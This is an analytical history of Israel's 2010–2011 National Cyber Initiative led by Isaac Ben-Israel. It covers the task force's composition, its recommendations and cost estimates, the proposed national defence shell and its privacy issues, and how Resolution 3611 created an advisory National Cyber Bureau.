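# Isaac Ben-Israel's National Cyber Initiative and the founding of Israel's National Cyber Bureau, 2010–2011

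## How the review was commissioned and who carried it out

The National Cyber Initiative was a review of Israel's policy on computer security and computing research. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu commissioned it in November 2010. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and professor at Tel Aviv University, led the task force that carried it out. At the time he also chaired the National Council for Research and Development, an advisory council in the Ministry of Science. The task force reported in May 2011, and in August the government acted on its advice by passing Resolution 3611, which created a National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office.

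"National Cyber Initiative" is the name of both the review and its report, *המיזם הקיברנטי הלאומי* (Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2011). The report had a classified part and an unclassified part, the latter nearly 180 pages long in a draft marked "version 03". The report defined "cyberspace" as computers, automated systems and networks, together with their software, data and users.

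### The arrangement of 2002

Israel already had a system for protecting its most important computers. Around the turn of the century, Mafat, the research directorate of the Ministry of Defence, warned other branches of government that civilian infrastructure was vulnerable. Tabansky writes in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense* that the government asked the National Security Council for a strategy. Ben-Israel probably headed Mafat when it gave the warning. He took over the directorate in January 1998 and left the military in 2002, according to the biography published by Cyber Week, Tel Aviv University's annual security conference.

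The result was Resolution B/84, which a ministerial committee passed on 11 December 2002. Tabansky (2013), in *Cyberdefense Policy of Israel*, describes how it worked. The state listed public and private organisations whose computer systems it considered critical, a little over a dozen at first. Each organisation paid to operate, protect, maintain, upgrade, back up and recover its own critical systems, including any changes and equipment the supervisor demanded. Each also had to employ dedicated security staff, and executives who neglected the requirements faced sanctions.

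Each ministry's security chief supervised the bodies under that ministry, so the Ministry of Communications was responsible for the telephone company Bezeq. A steering committee under the national security adviser set policy. The technical authority was Re'em, the National Information Security Authority, a unit of the Shin Bet security service. Re'em assessed threats, proposed which systems to classify as critical, pooled intelligence, developed methods of protection, set standards and instructed the organisations on the list. It also supported research and built up expertise with partners in Israel and abroad.

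Tabansky argues that the Shin Bet was chosen over the army because putting soldiers in charge of civilian companies' computers would have raised a legal problem and, more importantly, an ethical one. Israeli law lets the Shin Bet and the police intervene in civilian matters for security purposes. The Shin Bet also already had an information security unit, which looked after embassies and state-owned companies.

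The same design left most of the country out. Re'em had authority only over the bodies on the list, and the police dealt only with computer crime in the strict sense. No one protected small and medium businesses, non-governmental organisations or ordinary citizens. Many local services were also unprotected, and the task force later counted municipal services, health care, food supply and schools among the possible targets. The omission made some sense in 2002, when planners worried mainly about an enemy striking strategic infrastructure without having to get past the army. Extending this system to everyone would also have been awkward because, as Tabansky points out, a security service with access to other people's networks may be tempted to use that access for its main job. He adds that the Shin Bet never did so.

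By 2011 the task force had also found that even the state bodies covered by the arrangement had too little protection, that the steering committee struggled to carry out its responsibilities, and that Israeli law was out of date.

### Stuxnet and the choice of a leader

The malware Stuxnet became public in July 2010. It had slowly damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by reprogramming the Siemens controllers that ran them. Tabansky credits the discovery with pushing computer security to the top of political agendas worldwide, and he says Netanyahu approached Ben-Israel directly after it.

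Stuxnet probably explains the timing of the review better than the concern behind it. Israeli planners had worked since 2002 on the scenario of code that breaks machinery, but politicians and the public could not see the danger until 2010. Tabansky discusses Stuxnet under the heading of alleged operations, in a section on Israel's own armed forces. In his 2013 article he describes a slower process, with growing calls for reform and "several attempts to initiate a change" before Netanyahu acted. Israel's National Cyber Bureau, in its account of its own origins, cites only the development of cyberspace and growing threats.

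According to Tabansky, Netanyahu first asked the National Security Council to run the review, and turned to Ben-Israel only after the council apparently "did not fulfil this task". Tabansky gives no reason for the failure and leaves the episode out of his later article. He was also a researcher at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, a Tel Aviv University group that Ben-Israel founded and heads, so his account comes from Ben-Israel's side. The council may have been slow because a serious review would have meant criticising its own work, since it had prepared the 2002 arrangement and its counter-terrorism headquarters managed the steering committee.

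Ben-Israel chaired the High Committee for Science and Technology, whose members ran university funding, defence research, industrial research grants and the treasury's budget department. Unlike a security body, this science council already brought together the people who controlled research money. Their agreement was necessary if the aim was to build an industry and a research base as well as a defence. Ben-Israel's years at Mafat presumably helped him deal with the generals.

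The council had no operational arm and could not make the defence establishment share information. The subcommittee on policy and legislation had no detailed information on Mafat's projects, even though the head of Mafat sat on the High Committee. The subcommittee also could not get even a preliminary picture of Israel's security cooperation with foreign partners.

The choice of a science council also seems to have shaped the question the review asked. The subcommittee on defence wrote that it had asked what Israel should encourage in order to develop the field, and had not dealt directly with how to defend the country in the short term. Its question was reasonable for a research council, but did not directly address what to do if something like Stuxnet hit an Israeli power station the next month.

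### The mandate

The vision that guided the task force was to preserve Israel's standing as a centre for developing information technology and to give it "superpower capabilities in cyberspace", in Tabansky's translation, in order to secure its economic and national resilience as an open, democratic, knowledge-based society. The target was to place Israel among the world's five leading countries in cyberspace by 2015. Neither statement specifies how to measure a country's rank, so it was hard to check whether Israel had met the target.

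Three questions guided the work:

- What steps would develop the cyber field in Israel and secure the country's place in the world?
- What knowledge infrastructure did Israel need for supercomputing?
- What changes in organisation, responsibility, policy and regulation would let Israel cope with the challenges and threats?

The second question, as originally worded, was about supercomputing, which seems out of place in a security review. A whole subcommittee worked on it. Tabansky's later article words it more generally, as a question about infrastructure for "cyber technology". Only the third question is directly about defence, so the mandate was at least as much about research and industry as about security.

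Sources disagree about when the review began. Tabansky writes that Ben-Israel accepted the request in August 2010. The Cyber Week website gives 2011 in its biography of Ben-Israel and 2010 elsewhere. Ben-Israel's covering letter to Netanyahu gives 17 November 2010, and Israel's National Cyber Bureau also gives November. This report uses the November date for the formal appointment because Ben-Israel was writing to the man who had made the appointment, and because the interval to May 2011 fits the "about half a year" that the task force says it worked.

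August could still be right for an informal request, since there are traces of earlier activity. The report's annexes include a letter dated 22 October 2010 from Guy Tel-Zur, a supercomputing researcher at Ben-Gurion University who served on the task force. Its glossary also cites a work by "Levi and others" called *The National Cyber Initiative* and dates it to 2009. The date may be a misprint, or the work may be a forerunner of the review.

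### The people

For the review Ben-Israel enlarged the High Committee. Its regular members included Manuel Trajtenberg, who headed the budgeting committee for higher education, Ophir Shoham of Mafat, Ruth Arnon of the Israel Academy of Sciences, and Eugene Kandel, head of the National Economic Council in the Prime Minister's Office. The additions came almost entirely from the security side:

- Nadav Zafrir, commander of the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200
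- Ayala Hakim, who commanded the army's computing and information technology unit
- Erez Kreiner, head of Re'em
- Nitzan Nuriel, head of the counter-terrorism headquarters in the National Security Council
- Dubi Schwartz, chief scientist of the Atomic Energy Commission

More than 80 people took part, and subcommittees did most of the work. The report by Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology and its appendix list the subcommittees' tasks and chairs.

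| Subcommittee | Task | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, monitoring and control | Present and future needs in cyber defence, including those of the economy and society | Danny Dolev, Hebrew University |
| Ciphers and simulation | Needs in cryptography and in simulated networks for testing attack and defence | Mina Teicher, Bar-Ilan University |
| Supercomputing and broadband | Needs in high-performance computing and fast communications | Jacob Nagel, deputy head of Mafat for science |
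| Operations | Steps to develop the ability to act in cyberspace | No name in the appendix |
| Economic benefits | Whether the proposals would pay off for the economy and for industry | Eugene Kandel, National Economic Council |
| Academic benefits | What universities needed and what they could contribute | Ehud Gazit, Tel Aviv University |
| Policy and legislation | Gaps between Israel and other countries in research policy, cooperation, standards and law | Deborah Housen-Couriel, Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, jointly with Nitzan Nuriel |
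| Regulating the protection of vital systems | The state of existing protection, and an overall policy | Nitzan Nuriel, counter-terrorism headquarters |

The operations subcommittee probably explains why counts of the subcommittees differ. Tabansky counted seven in 2013 but eight in a later article, including one that was classified. The report's main text describes eight, but its appendix lists members for only seven, and it has no chapter on operations. The academic subcommittee credits a named member of the operations subcommittee with written input, so the operations subcommittee did exist. It was most likely the classified one, and Tabansky probably based his first count on the published lists. Its subject would explain the secrecy, since "acting" in cyberspace presumably includes attacking.

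The consultancy Shaldor analysed costs and benefits. One of its vice-presidents, Zvika Bendet, sat on the economic subcommittee, and two of its consultants helped to write that subcommittee's report. Ram Levi, a research fellow at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, was secretary to the whole review, edited its report and sat on three subcommittees. Housen-Couriel co-chaired another. Through the two of them, Ben-Israel's own university group had a good deal of influence over what the review's report said.

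One of the less prominent members, Eviatar Matania, was responsible for the elite military training programme Talpiot at Mafat. He sat on the academic subcommittee and later headed the Bureau. Another, Buky Carmeli of the Ministry of Defence, sat on the subcommittees on defence and on regulation, and later headed the National Cyber Security Authority, the operational body for civilian defence.

Putting the heads of the existing agencies on the task force made them less likely to fight the plan, since they had helped write it, but it also meant that they were judging themselves. Nuriel's headquarters managed the steering committee under Resolution B/84, and Nuriel chaired the subcommittee that examined how well the resolution was working. The head of Re'em was a member (listed there as "Erez K.", though another list gives his full name). The subcommittee was willing to replace the steering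 committee but concluded, perhaps correctly, that the division of responsibility among the bodies doing the protecting needed no change.

The membership lists published in the appendix include no privacy or civil-liberties organisation and nobody from the Ministry of Justice. Yet the ministry's Law, Information and Technology Authority worked on protecting personal data, and the defence subcommittee named it among the government's centres of expertise. Housen-Couriel is the only member identified as a lawyer. The Ministry of Communications was also absent, although the policy subcommittee noted that its minister had wide powers over the companies that route most of Israel's traffic. Two security company executives, Dorit Dor of Check Point and Lior Frenkel of Waterfall, served on the defence subcommittee. Small firms, hospitals and local authorities, which the 2002 arrangement had left exposed,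 had no representatives.

The defence subcommittee acknowledged that some of its projects would require analysing users' data, which conflicted in principle with users' privacy. It wanted every project to include an independent assessment of possible harm. But it called this a partial, preliminary answer, and wrote that cyber defence was too complex a problem to treat properly with the time and resources it had. The lack of time also affected consultation. When the academic subcommittee invited researchers to a round table on 10 February 2011, the dean of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Haifa declined, partly because of the short notice.

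## What the task force recommended

The shortage of time also affected the draft for comment from Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology. Its chapters on the prime minister's directives, the scope of the work, the general strategy and the recommendations contain only their titles. The ten recommendations therefore appear only in the executive summary, as bullet points with very little argument. Readers have to look for the reasons in the subcommittees' chapters, and the subcommittees did not always agree. The classified second part presumably covers operations, so the public text probably makes the plan look more defensive than it was.

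### The gap in civilian defence

The main finding was that no national body was responsible for civilian computers beyond the critical ones that Re'em supervised. The defence subcommittee found that the rest of the civilian sector had no body with legal powers, no national guidance, and no ability to respond to an attack in quiet times or in an emergency.

In *The Fifth Fighting Space*, Levi calls hospitals, clinics, local councils and gas plants "sub-critical". The country could cope with losing any one of them, but losing many at once would be a serious blow. Under the 2002 arrangement, officials protected each vital system without considering its connections to others, so they had no good way to deal with this danger.

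The defence subcommittee rejected treating computer attacks as a military threat and leaving the research to the defence budget, though this had seemed natural at first sight. Its reason was that many potential attackers are not armies, and many potential targets, such as banks, transport and mobile phones, are civilian. Most of the country's production and its citizens' welfare depend on organisations outside the protected defence sector, and an attacker could disrupt normal life without touching anything on the critical list. This is a good argument that civilians need protection, but it does not establish who should provide it.

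The subcommittee also listed less obvious dangers, including attacks on the small computers inside cars and damage to public morale. Tabansky notes that earlier Israeli threat estimates had concentrated on physical damage, and that this was the first to mention morale.

### The ten recommendations

The consultancy Shaldor estimated costs for nine groups of projects, which correspond closely to the first nine recommendations. The table gives its summary figures for five years, in millions of shekels (NIS).

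| No. | Recommendation | Total cost | Public share | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national headquarters (1a) and an operational body for the civilian sector (1b) | 50–100 | 90 | Marginal |
| 2 | Export rules and laws that help the industry | 50–100 | 50 | Marginal |
| 3 | Research (3a) and a national supercomputing centre (3b) | 350–450 | 380 | 40 |
| 4 | A simulation centre (4a) and a laboratory to certify products (4b) | 150–200 | 100 | 55 |
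| 5 | Education and public awareness | 300–350 | 325 | Marginal |
| 6 | Tools for emergencies and recovery | 100–150 | 55 | 55 |
| 7 | The national defence shell | 200–300 | 120 | 130 |
| 8 | Protection within organisations | 275–325 | 200 | 100 |
| 9 | Israeli-made products | 550–750 | 180 | 450 |
| 10 | Follow-up by the High Committee | About 1, under research | – | – |

The public shares add up to NIS 1.5 billion, roughly $400 million at the time. All these figures are approximate, and for recommendation 2 the text of the economic chapter gives NIS 200–250 million, while the table gives NIS 50–100 million.

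The list has thirteen recommendations if the lettered halves are counted separately. Levi counts twelve, perhaps from a later version. Levi says the task force wanted to expand Re'em, the existing information security authority, into an operational body that would also cover the civilian sector. The draft allows for either this expansion or a new body.

The headquarters in recommendation 1a was to replace the steering committee of 2002. It would write policy, start work on protective tools and regulations, and plan for emergencies, while the existing agencies kept their operational duties. Recommendation 1b, a single sentence, directly addressed the main finding. Shaldor assumed that a civilian authority of 40 people would cost NIS 13 million a year and a headquarters NIS 3 million, so the remedy for the largest gap was among the cheapest items in the plan.

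Recommendation 2 dealt mainly with exports. Companies wanted to know before they developed a product whether the state would let them sell it abroad, and the task force proposed advance rulings. The economic subcommittee valued the world market for "action" products, which presumably means tools for attack, at $1–1.5 billion. It suggested permitting exports that would not endanger Israel, were behind the technological frontier, or had substitutes on the market. None of these criteria concerned how a foreign buyer might use the tools against its own citizens. The task force also wanted a review of communications, criminal and emergency law.

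Under recommendation 3a, the state would pay for more research grants and university posts, and the army would change its policy on publishing academic work. The army's policy matters because universities promote people for what they publish, so secret work can hurt a career. The cipher subcommittee counted only about 20 academics in Israel working on cryptography, mostly on theory, and thought the defence establishment was short of 40 senior researchers in this and related fields. It suggested summer workshops, several months' leave for classified research, and limits on the defence establishment's right to forbid publication.

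The simulation centre was meant to fill a gap in the protection of critical systems, since nobody could rehearse an attack on a realistic copy of their networks. Operators planned their defences on paper and, at most, had a team playing the attacker test them. The subcommittee estimated that a basic capability would cost NIS 70 million over about five years, but could not yet estimate the cost of a full one.

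The proposed certification laboratory would test security products but would not issue the international certificate that Israeli companies went abroad to get. A middle-level certificate took about four months and cost about $350,000. The cipher subcommittee, which proposed the laboratory, noted that a manufacturer might petition the High Court if the laboratory rejected its product over a secret flaw and could not explain why.

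Recommendation 5 covered education from kindergarten to university and included cyber versions of the scouts and of the Gadna youth corps. Shaldor estimated that covering the whole school system would cost NIS 175 million a year and proposed a pilot at about 65 million. The defence subcommittee expected the full effect only after several decades, so most of this spending could do little to help Israel join the top five by 2015, as targeted.

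In recommendation 6, the planners assumed that some attacks would succeed, so they wanted backup systems, rehearsed recovery plans and perhaps a reserve force of computer specialists. The cost estimate leaves out duplicate communications lines, which Shaldor thought might cost from hundreds of millions to billions of shekels.

Under recommendations 8 and 9, which covered equipment, the government would start the development of tools such as decoy systems that lure attackers, then give them to organisations and citizens or sell them at a discount. Large organisations would have to report regularly to their boards on how well they could keep working under attack. The proposed Israeli-made products included an antivirus program, a secure compiler (the software that turns a programmer's code into a working program) and commercial cloud services. The defence subcommittee feared hostile code hidden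 in imported hardware. It wanted an Israeli antivirus program that could look for signs of attack that the state preferred to keep secret, though it did not expect the program to compete commercially.

Recommendation 10 called for the High Committee to monitor whatever the government approved and report to the prime minister, so the committee that had run the review would also have checked its results. The defence subcommittee insisted on measurable criteria of success but left each project to set its own technical criteria. The subcommittee's general criteria included jobs and economic efficiency, neither of which would show whether Israel had reached the top five.

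### An attack on the national defence shell

The national defence shell was the most ambitious of the defensive projects. The defence subcommittee described its parts in an annex. To see how they would work together, suppose someone abroad tries to break into the computers of a hospital that the shell protects.

Sensors where traffic enters Israel, and at key points inside the country, pick up the first signs of an attack, ideally while the enemy is still preparing it. Some of these sensors may be links to monitoring software that the hospital already runs. The sensors send data to an analysis centre, where computers use data mining and machine learning to search for suspicious patterns in real time and alert the control centre.

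Staff at the control centre, which would belong to the national headquarters, check the alert and pass it to more senior staff. Others take calls from the hospital, or contact other protected organisations if the attack is widespread. Investigators identify the method of attack and look for a remedy, which may mean writing new software. They can search archived traffic for earlier traces of the attack and replay old traffic in a simulator to test new detection methods.

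Once the control centre decides that the attack needs a response, an emergency response team takes over. It can block the attacking addresses, distribute protective tools, and contact the foreign state or internet provider where the attack originates. It also collects evidence for legal action. If the hospital counts as a strategic asset, the team sends people to the site. The subcommittee admitted that it had not yet defined the range of responses well, which leaves open questions such as who may order a block that also cuts off innocent users.

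Suitable analysis software did not yet exist. The subcommittee proposed starting with commercial products, adding purpose-built systems later, and continuing development for as long as the shell operated.

Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology printed two five-year estimates for the shell, NIS 400–500 million in the text of the economic chapter and NIS 200–300 million in its summary table. The difference probably comes from the running costs. Shaldor allowed NIS 125 million for development, 15 million for a physical centre and 55 million a year for maintenance and salaries, which it assumed would begin only after three years of development. Including two years of running costs brings the total to NIS 250 million, which fits the table, while including five brings it to 415 million, which fits the text. The defence annex estimates development alone at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

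The economic subcommittee expected private investors to provide about half the money, NIS 130 million, and hoped that Israeli firms could sell similar systems abroad. The defence annex also draws on Shaldor's analysis, but calls profits from foreign sales doubtful. Without those profits, the state would presumably have to pay much more.

### Privacy

The shell would have to examine ordinary users' data to find attacks, which creates the conflict with privacy that the defence subcommittee had acknowledged. As partial remedies, the subcommittee asked for the independent assessments of harm, full compliance with the law and as little leakage of private data as possible. It also asked for research into ways of getting useful results from data without exposing individuals. One such method is secure joint computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other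 their data.

The shell's design included two further safeguards. A tool would remove identifying details from archived data before researchers received it, and a regulatory unit would check that the shell complied with the law. But the unit would hardly be independent, because it would be part of the system it supervised and would also propose new legislation for the shell.

The archive itself would remain a problem. In an annex on cloud computing, the subcommittee warned that anyone holding a large amount of data can work out who a person's acquaintances are, and can sometimes draw conclusions even about people who do not use the service. The subcommittee had foreign companies and governments in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an Israeli archive of national traffic.

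### Where the subcommittees disagreed

The subcommittees differed most clearly over supercomputing. The supercomputing subcommittee said that progress in the field required a national research centre at an academic institution. The academic subcommittee wanted universities to have better computers of their own, and "not necessarily" a central service. It also asked for faster network connections.

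The positions of the supercomputing and academic groups were closer than they sound. The supercomputing group had surveyed the army, industry and universities and found that the worst shortage was of knowledge. Users who lacked machines could usually buy them if they had the money. The group therefore stressed that the centre would mainly do research, train specialists and advise users, rather than supply computer time. The academic group also asked for advice and training, and accepted that the defence establishment and industry needed a research centre.

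They still disagreed about where the machines should go. The proposed centre would have about 20 researchers and cost NIS 44 million a year once established, including 30 million for its own laboratory. The group estimated that the first five years would cost about NIS 177 million. It justified the laboratory by arguing that a supercomputing centre without serious computers would have little influence. It also warned the government to reject the idea if it planned to fund the centre only once, since supercomputers become uneconomic after three or four years. An earlier inter-university centre had bought machines that soon went out of date for lack of further investment.

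The supercomputing group's own survey supports the academic group's case. Nearly all university researchers worked on local machines, some needed much larger ones, and slow connections made remote computers hard or impossible to use. A central laboratory would do little for those researchers unless the universities also had better networks. The executive summary included both the centre and upgrades to university equipment, but gave no order of priority in case money ran short.

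The subcommittees also differed somewhat over who should defend what. The regulation subcommittee wanted to keep the existing division of responsibility, while the defence subcommittee, which considered the whole country, wanted a body with powers over the civilian sector. Recommendations 1a and 1b reconcile the two on paper by keeping the existing agencies' duties and assigning someone to cover the rest. The executive summary offers Re'em as an option for the extra work, but does not discuss that this would have extended a security service's reach from a short list of organisations to much of civilian life.

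The subcommittees also disagreed about recommendations 8 and 9. The defence subcommittee expected the proposed tools to strengthen civilian systems such as traffic lights and internet communications. The economic subcommittee thought they mattered only for defence and wanted the defence establishment to consider them within its own budget, outside the initiative. The executive summary kept both recommendations. The figures for Israeli-made products are especially hard to believe. Private investors were to contribute NIS 450 million, more than half of the plan's private funding, yet the economic subcommittee doubted that anyone could export the products or even sell them in Israel.

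### The economic case for a cyber industry

The economic subcommittee argued that a strong industry and a strong national defence would each make the other cheaper. Companies would train specialists and develop tools quickly, and the state's defence needs would give them a first customer. The subcommittee also gave familiar reasons why markets may invest too little. National defence benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, knowledge spreads between firms, and a single project is riskier for its investors than many projects together are for the economy. The government was already regulating, buying, producing and subsidising in this field, so the subcommittee thought the question was how it should intervene.

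Several of the subcommittee's own findings weaken the case for extra subsidies. It saw no shortage of private capital and no serious lack of research infrastructure holding back growth. It expected the industry's share of state research grants to rise even without special treatment. It also warned that there was almost no unemployment among computer specialists, so new projects would largely take workers from other firms and might push up wages throughout the sector. The economy would then gain much less than the number of new jobs suggested.

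The remaining recommendations mostly called for better coordination. The subcommittee proposed a dedicated office for the industry, clearer export rules, and more openness about the defence establishment's development plans. It also wanted the army to have companies do more of its development work, as the air force had done with weapons. The army might pay less than foreign customers in return for helping to design a product and promising to buy it.

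The subcommittee did not compare cyber with other fields that the state might support, although Israel had followed a neutral policy on industrial research for four decades. It also did not rank the projects. It marked the groups behind recommendations 8 and 9 as having little effect on the industry, and left all other priorities to depend on national defence needs and available funding.

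## How the report became Resolution 3611 and a working Bureau

The task force had not ranked its projects, so Netanyahu and his ministers had to decide which ones to pursue. In his covering letter dated 5 May 2011, which the Ministry of Science and Technology printed with the report, Ben-Israel recommended that the president, the cabinet, the chief of staff and the heads of the Shin Bet and Mossad see the full version. Several of them ran agencies whose consent the plan would need.

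Netanyahu presented the plan at a press conference on 18 May. The cabinet did not vote on the new body until August, although Globes' *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce* says the government established it on the day of the press conference. Netanyahu promised a special budget for a five-year plan that included a supercomputing centre at a university, more students, help for researchers returning from abroad and fewer obstacles to exports. law.co.il's *Israel prepares for cyber attack* (2011) reports that he spoke of hundreds of millions of shekels over the next few years.

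By then the new body's main task had become expanding the defence of vital infrastructure, which Re'em already supervised in part, whereas the task force's main finding concerned everyone else. Netanyahu's office illustrated the threat with attacks on websites, including one that shut down the Bank of Israel's site in 2008. Ben-Israel thought this gave the wrong picture of the threat. At a conference of his university workshop that year, covered by the science news site Hayadan, he complained that people thought of cyber attacks as a few days without internet, when hackers could paralyse civilian infrastructure.

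In early July Ben-Israel told the Knesset's science committee that Israel had no adequate response to targeted attacks on civilians. He again recommended a headquarters under the prime minister and a separate office for infrastructure and the civil sector, according to Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011). So the proposal still included the operational body a month before the cabinet voted on 7 August.

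### An adviser to the prime minister

The Government of Israel's *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011), an unofficial English translation of Resolution 3611, does not mention the goal of joining the world's top five or the date 2015. Israel's National Cyber Bureau later described reaching the top five as its vision, but gave the timeframe only as "within a relatively short number of years".

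Ministers made the Bureau an advisory body. It would recommend national policy to the prime minister and the government, and promote the policy once they had approved it. Its 19 tasks included defining an annual "threat of reference", the official description of the threat that defenders should prepare for. Others were to plan for emergencies, run exercises, combine intelligence from different agencies, warn the public and encourage industry. None of these tasks let it order a company to protect its computers.

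The prime minister would appoint the head of the Bureau for three years, with a possible extension of three more. The head would earn as much as the director-general of a ministry and report directly to the prime minister, who had to reconsider the reporting arrangement within two years. Ministers also waived the usual public tender for the first appointment.

Although the Bureau had a direct line to the prime minister, it had to give the government its advice on foreign affairs and security through the National Security Council, which would also prepare the government's discussions and follow up its decisions on the Bureau's behalf. Many of the most serious attacks would presumably come from foreign states, so this covered much of the Bureau's work. The council, which had apparently failed to carry out the original review, therefore kept considerable influence over the result.

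The resolution did not apply to the "special bodies": the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad and the defence establishment, which included private suppliers that made security equipment. The Bureau had 120 days to agree separate arrangements with these bodies. The exemption was awkward for the Bureau, which was supposed to assemble the national intelligence picture from agencies that the resolution did not bind.

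Ministers were equally careful with the Shin Bet's Re'em unit, letting the Bureau's head propose changes to its civilian duties only on the recommendation of the head of the Shin Bet. For the time being they also kept the steering committee that the task force had wanted to replace, and gave the national security adviser's seat on it to the head of the Bureau.

### The power to assign responsibility

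The Bureau had one power of its own, which the resolution calls acting as a "regulating body". It could decide which organisation was responsible for a subject, but only if there was clearly no responsible organisation or if several organisations were failing to coordinate.

Suppose no public body is responsible for protecting the computers of private clinics. The Bureau could assign the job to the Ministry of Health, and its decision would take effect 30 days after publication. If the head of the ministry objected in writing, the disputed part would be put on hold and the dispute would go to the prime minister, who could settle it or bring it to the government or the ministerial committee on national security within 120 days. Without a ruling, the disputed part would stay on hold and the clinics would still have no supervisor.

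If instead the ministry already had the job and was doing it badly, the Bureau could advise, persuade or complain to the prime minister, but it could not give the job to anyone else. Even in the first case, the Bureau could only choose the supervisor, not make a clinic buy better equipment.

### What the ministers kept and what they left out

The Bureau's head had 90 days from appointment to submit a work plan based on Ben-Israel's principles. Article 3 of Addendum A lists eight items for the plan, each corresponding to part of the task force's report.

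| Item in the work plan | Recommendation | What the ministers changed or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the higher education authorities to consider an academic cyber research centre | 3a | The task force wanted the centre established, with more grants and posts |
| 2. Promote a national knowledge centre for high-performance computing | 3b | No laboratory, and no commitment to fund the centre for at least ten years |
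| 3. Develop simulation and national accreditation | 4a and 4b | No rules requiring exercises or the use of approved products |
| 4. Improve export procedures and oversight | 2 | No advance rulings for companies |
| 5. Develop tools for emergencies | 6 | No regular recovery drills |
| 6. Develop a national defence shell | 7 | No supervision of the shell to protect privacy |
| 7. Develop solutions for local defence | 8 | No regular reports to company boards |
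| 8. Develop domestic technologies | 9 | No list of products |

Some of the missing detail would not normally belong in a cabinet resolution, but the text also omits most of the obligations the task force had wanted to impose on organisations. It does not contain the word "privacy". The resolution carries out recommendation 1a by creating the Bureau. The work plan leaves out recommendation 5, on education, though the Bureau's general tasks cover it.

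For most of the Initiative's recommendations, ministers approved only the writing of a plan and left the budget for a later decision. Tabansky writes that the resolution adopted the recommendations, and Levi writes that the government approved them, but both overstate what ministers decided.

Resolution 3611's most important omission was recommendation 1b, which called for an operational body for the civilian sector. Article E of Addendum B instead gave the Bureau's head 120 days from the start of work to propose a "comprehensive defensive concept" to replace the 2002 arrangement. This postponed the decision on who would defend civilians. The government created an operational Authority only in February 2015, through its *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015), which refers back to article E.

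Ministers also left out recommendation 10, under which the High Committee would have monitored progress. That role would have given the committee a reason to ask about the missing parts of the plan. Ben-Israel's National Council for Research and Development could keep promoting the plan, but only until the Bureau opened. After that, the Bureau was responsible for following up the government's cyber decisions, including those it was meant to carry out itself.

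### Why an advisory body

Ministers could create an advisory body quickly, by resolution and without a new law, and they did so three months after receiving the report. The body took no powers from the security services, which presumably made their consent easier to get. An operational body would have forced ministers to settle the Shin Bet's civilian role at once, a question the task force had also left open.

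The Bureau was limited by needing other people's agreement for almost everything. Israel's State Comptroller, who audited the country's cyber preparations between 2013 and 2015, found that the Bureau had missed the 120-day deadline for the defensive concept. In August 2012, the Bureau recommended that ministries use their existing powers to regulate cyber defence in their own sectors, but the Comptroller found that some of those regulators were still inactive when the audit ended three years later.

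Weak authority seems to have caused this, though probably not alone. The Comptroller also criticised the Bureau's staff work, including its failure to set out the cost of the alternative arrangements for defence. Starting with an advisory body still seems reasonable, given how little the agencies had agreed on by August 2011. The deadline is harder to justify, because it gave a new office four months to resolve a dispute that ministers had just avoided.

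### The first year

Netanyahu chose Eviatar Matania, who had sat on the review's academic subcommittee, as the first head. Israel Defense's *Head of Israel’s National Cyber Directorate to Step Down* dates the appointment to 2011. The Bureau's biography of Matania lists degrees in physics and mathematics, a doctorate in judgment and decision making, and experience with national research projects, but mentions no work in computer security. This background suited an office that would mainly plan and coordinate.

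The Bureau began work in January 2012, the same month a hacker calling himself 0xomar stole the credit card details of about 15,000 Israelis. The theft was an example of the civilian weakness the task force had described, but the new office had no response team to send. Ben-Israel said in an interview for The Times of Israel's *PM’s cyber committee to decide which is more important* that the Bureau would set policy and recommend laws. He added that the state might have to compel banks to protect their customers, because the banks might not pay for it voluntarily.

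On 6 June 2012 Matania told a conference at Tel Aviv University that Netanyahu had approved the Bureau's budget and work plan. The plan included a national situation room to combine information from different organisations, and a committee from all sectors to draft the main lines of regulation (diplomacy.co.il, 2012). The Bureau was still working on its defensive concept, although the 120 days had run out in about May. JTA's *Israel opens up about national cyber plans* reports that Defence Minister Ehud Barak had just acknowledged Israel's offensive cyber activity for the first time. That activity belonged to the special bodies and fell outside the resolution.

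Most of the first programmes with published budgets paid for research, industry and training:

- Kidma, a programme for companies run with the chief scientist of the industry ministry: NIS 80 million over two years from 2013
- Masad, for technology with both civilian and military uses, run with Mafat: NIS 10 million for 2012–2013
- An academic research fund, run with the science ministry: NIS 32 million for 2012–2014
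- Scholarships for advanced degrees, also with the science ministry: NIS 16 million for 2012–2014

The Bureau also supported Magshimim Leumit, a three-year course for outstanding teenagers in outlying areas. The Bureau's summary of its early work does not mention the supercomputing centre, the simulation centre, the certification laboratory or the defence shell. The summary is only a selection, so work on these projects may have begun. But grants and scholarships were easier to start, because existing ministries could administer them and nobody lost authority.

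A version of the research centre was set up at Tel Aviv University. iHLS's *Tel Aviv University’s New Cyber Center* reports a starting budget of NIS 10 million, half from the government through the national cyber body and half from the university. Ben-Israel headed the centre while still chairing the National Council for Research and Development, so he benefited directly from a recommendation of the review he had led.

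When Matania briefed the cabinet later in 2012, Netanyahu promised a "digital Iron Dome", a reference to Israel's missile defence system. The Yeshiva World also quotes Eugene Kandel, who called cyber security "a new growth engine for the economy". In its report, however, Kandel's subcommittee had doubted how much the economy would gain.

### The money

Published figures for the Bureau's budget range from NIS 4.5 million to NIS 2.5 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

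Globes reported in July 2011 that the NIS 100 million was for the headquarters alone. This is hard to believe, since Shaldor had estimated that a headquarters would cost NIS 3 million a year. Shaldor's five-year estimate for the headquarters and the civilian body together was NIS 50–100 million, and Globes probably applied the top of that range to the headquarters alone.

The resolution capped the Bureau's spending on setup and operations in 2011 at NIS 4.5 million, with fewer than five months of the year remaining. The cap did not cover the programmes, whose budget the prime minister was to settle with the finance minister and bring to the government within two months.

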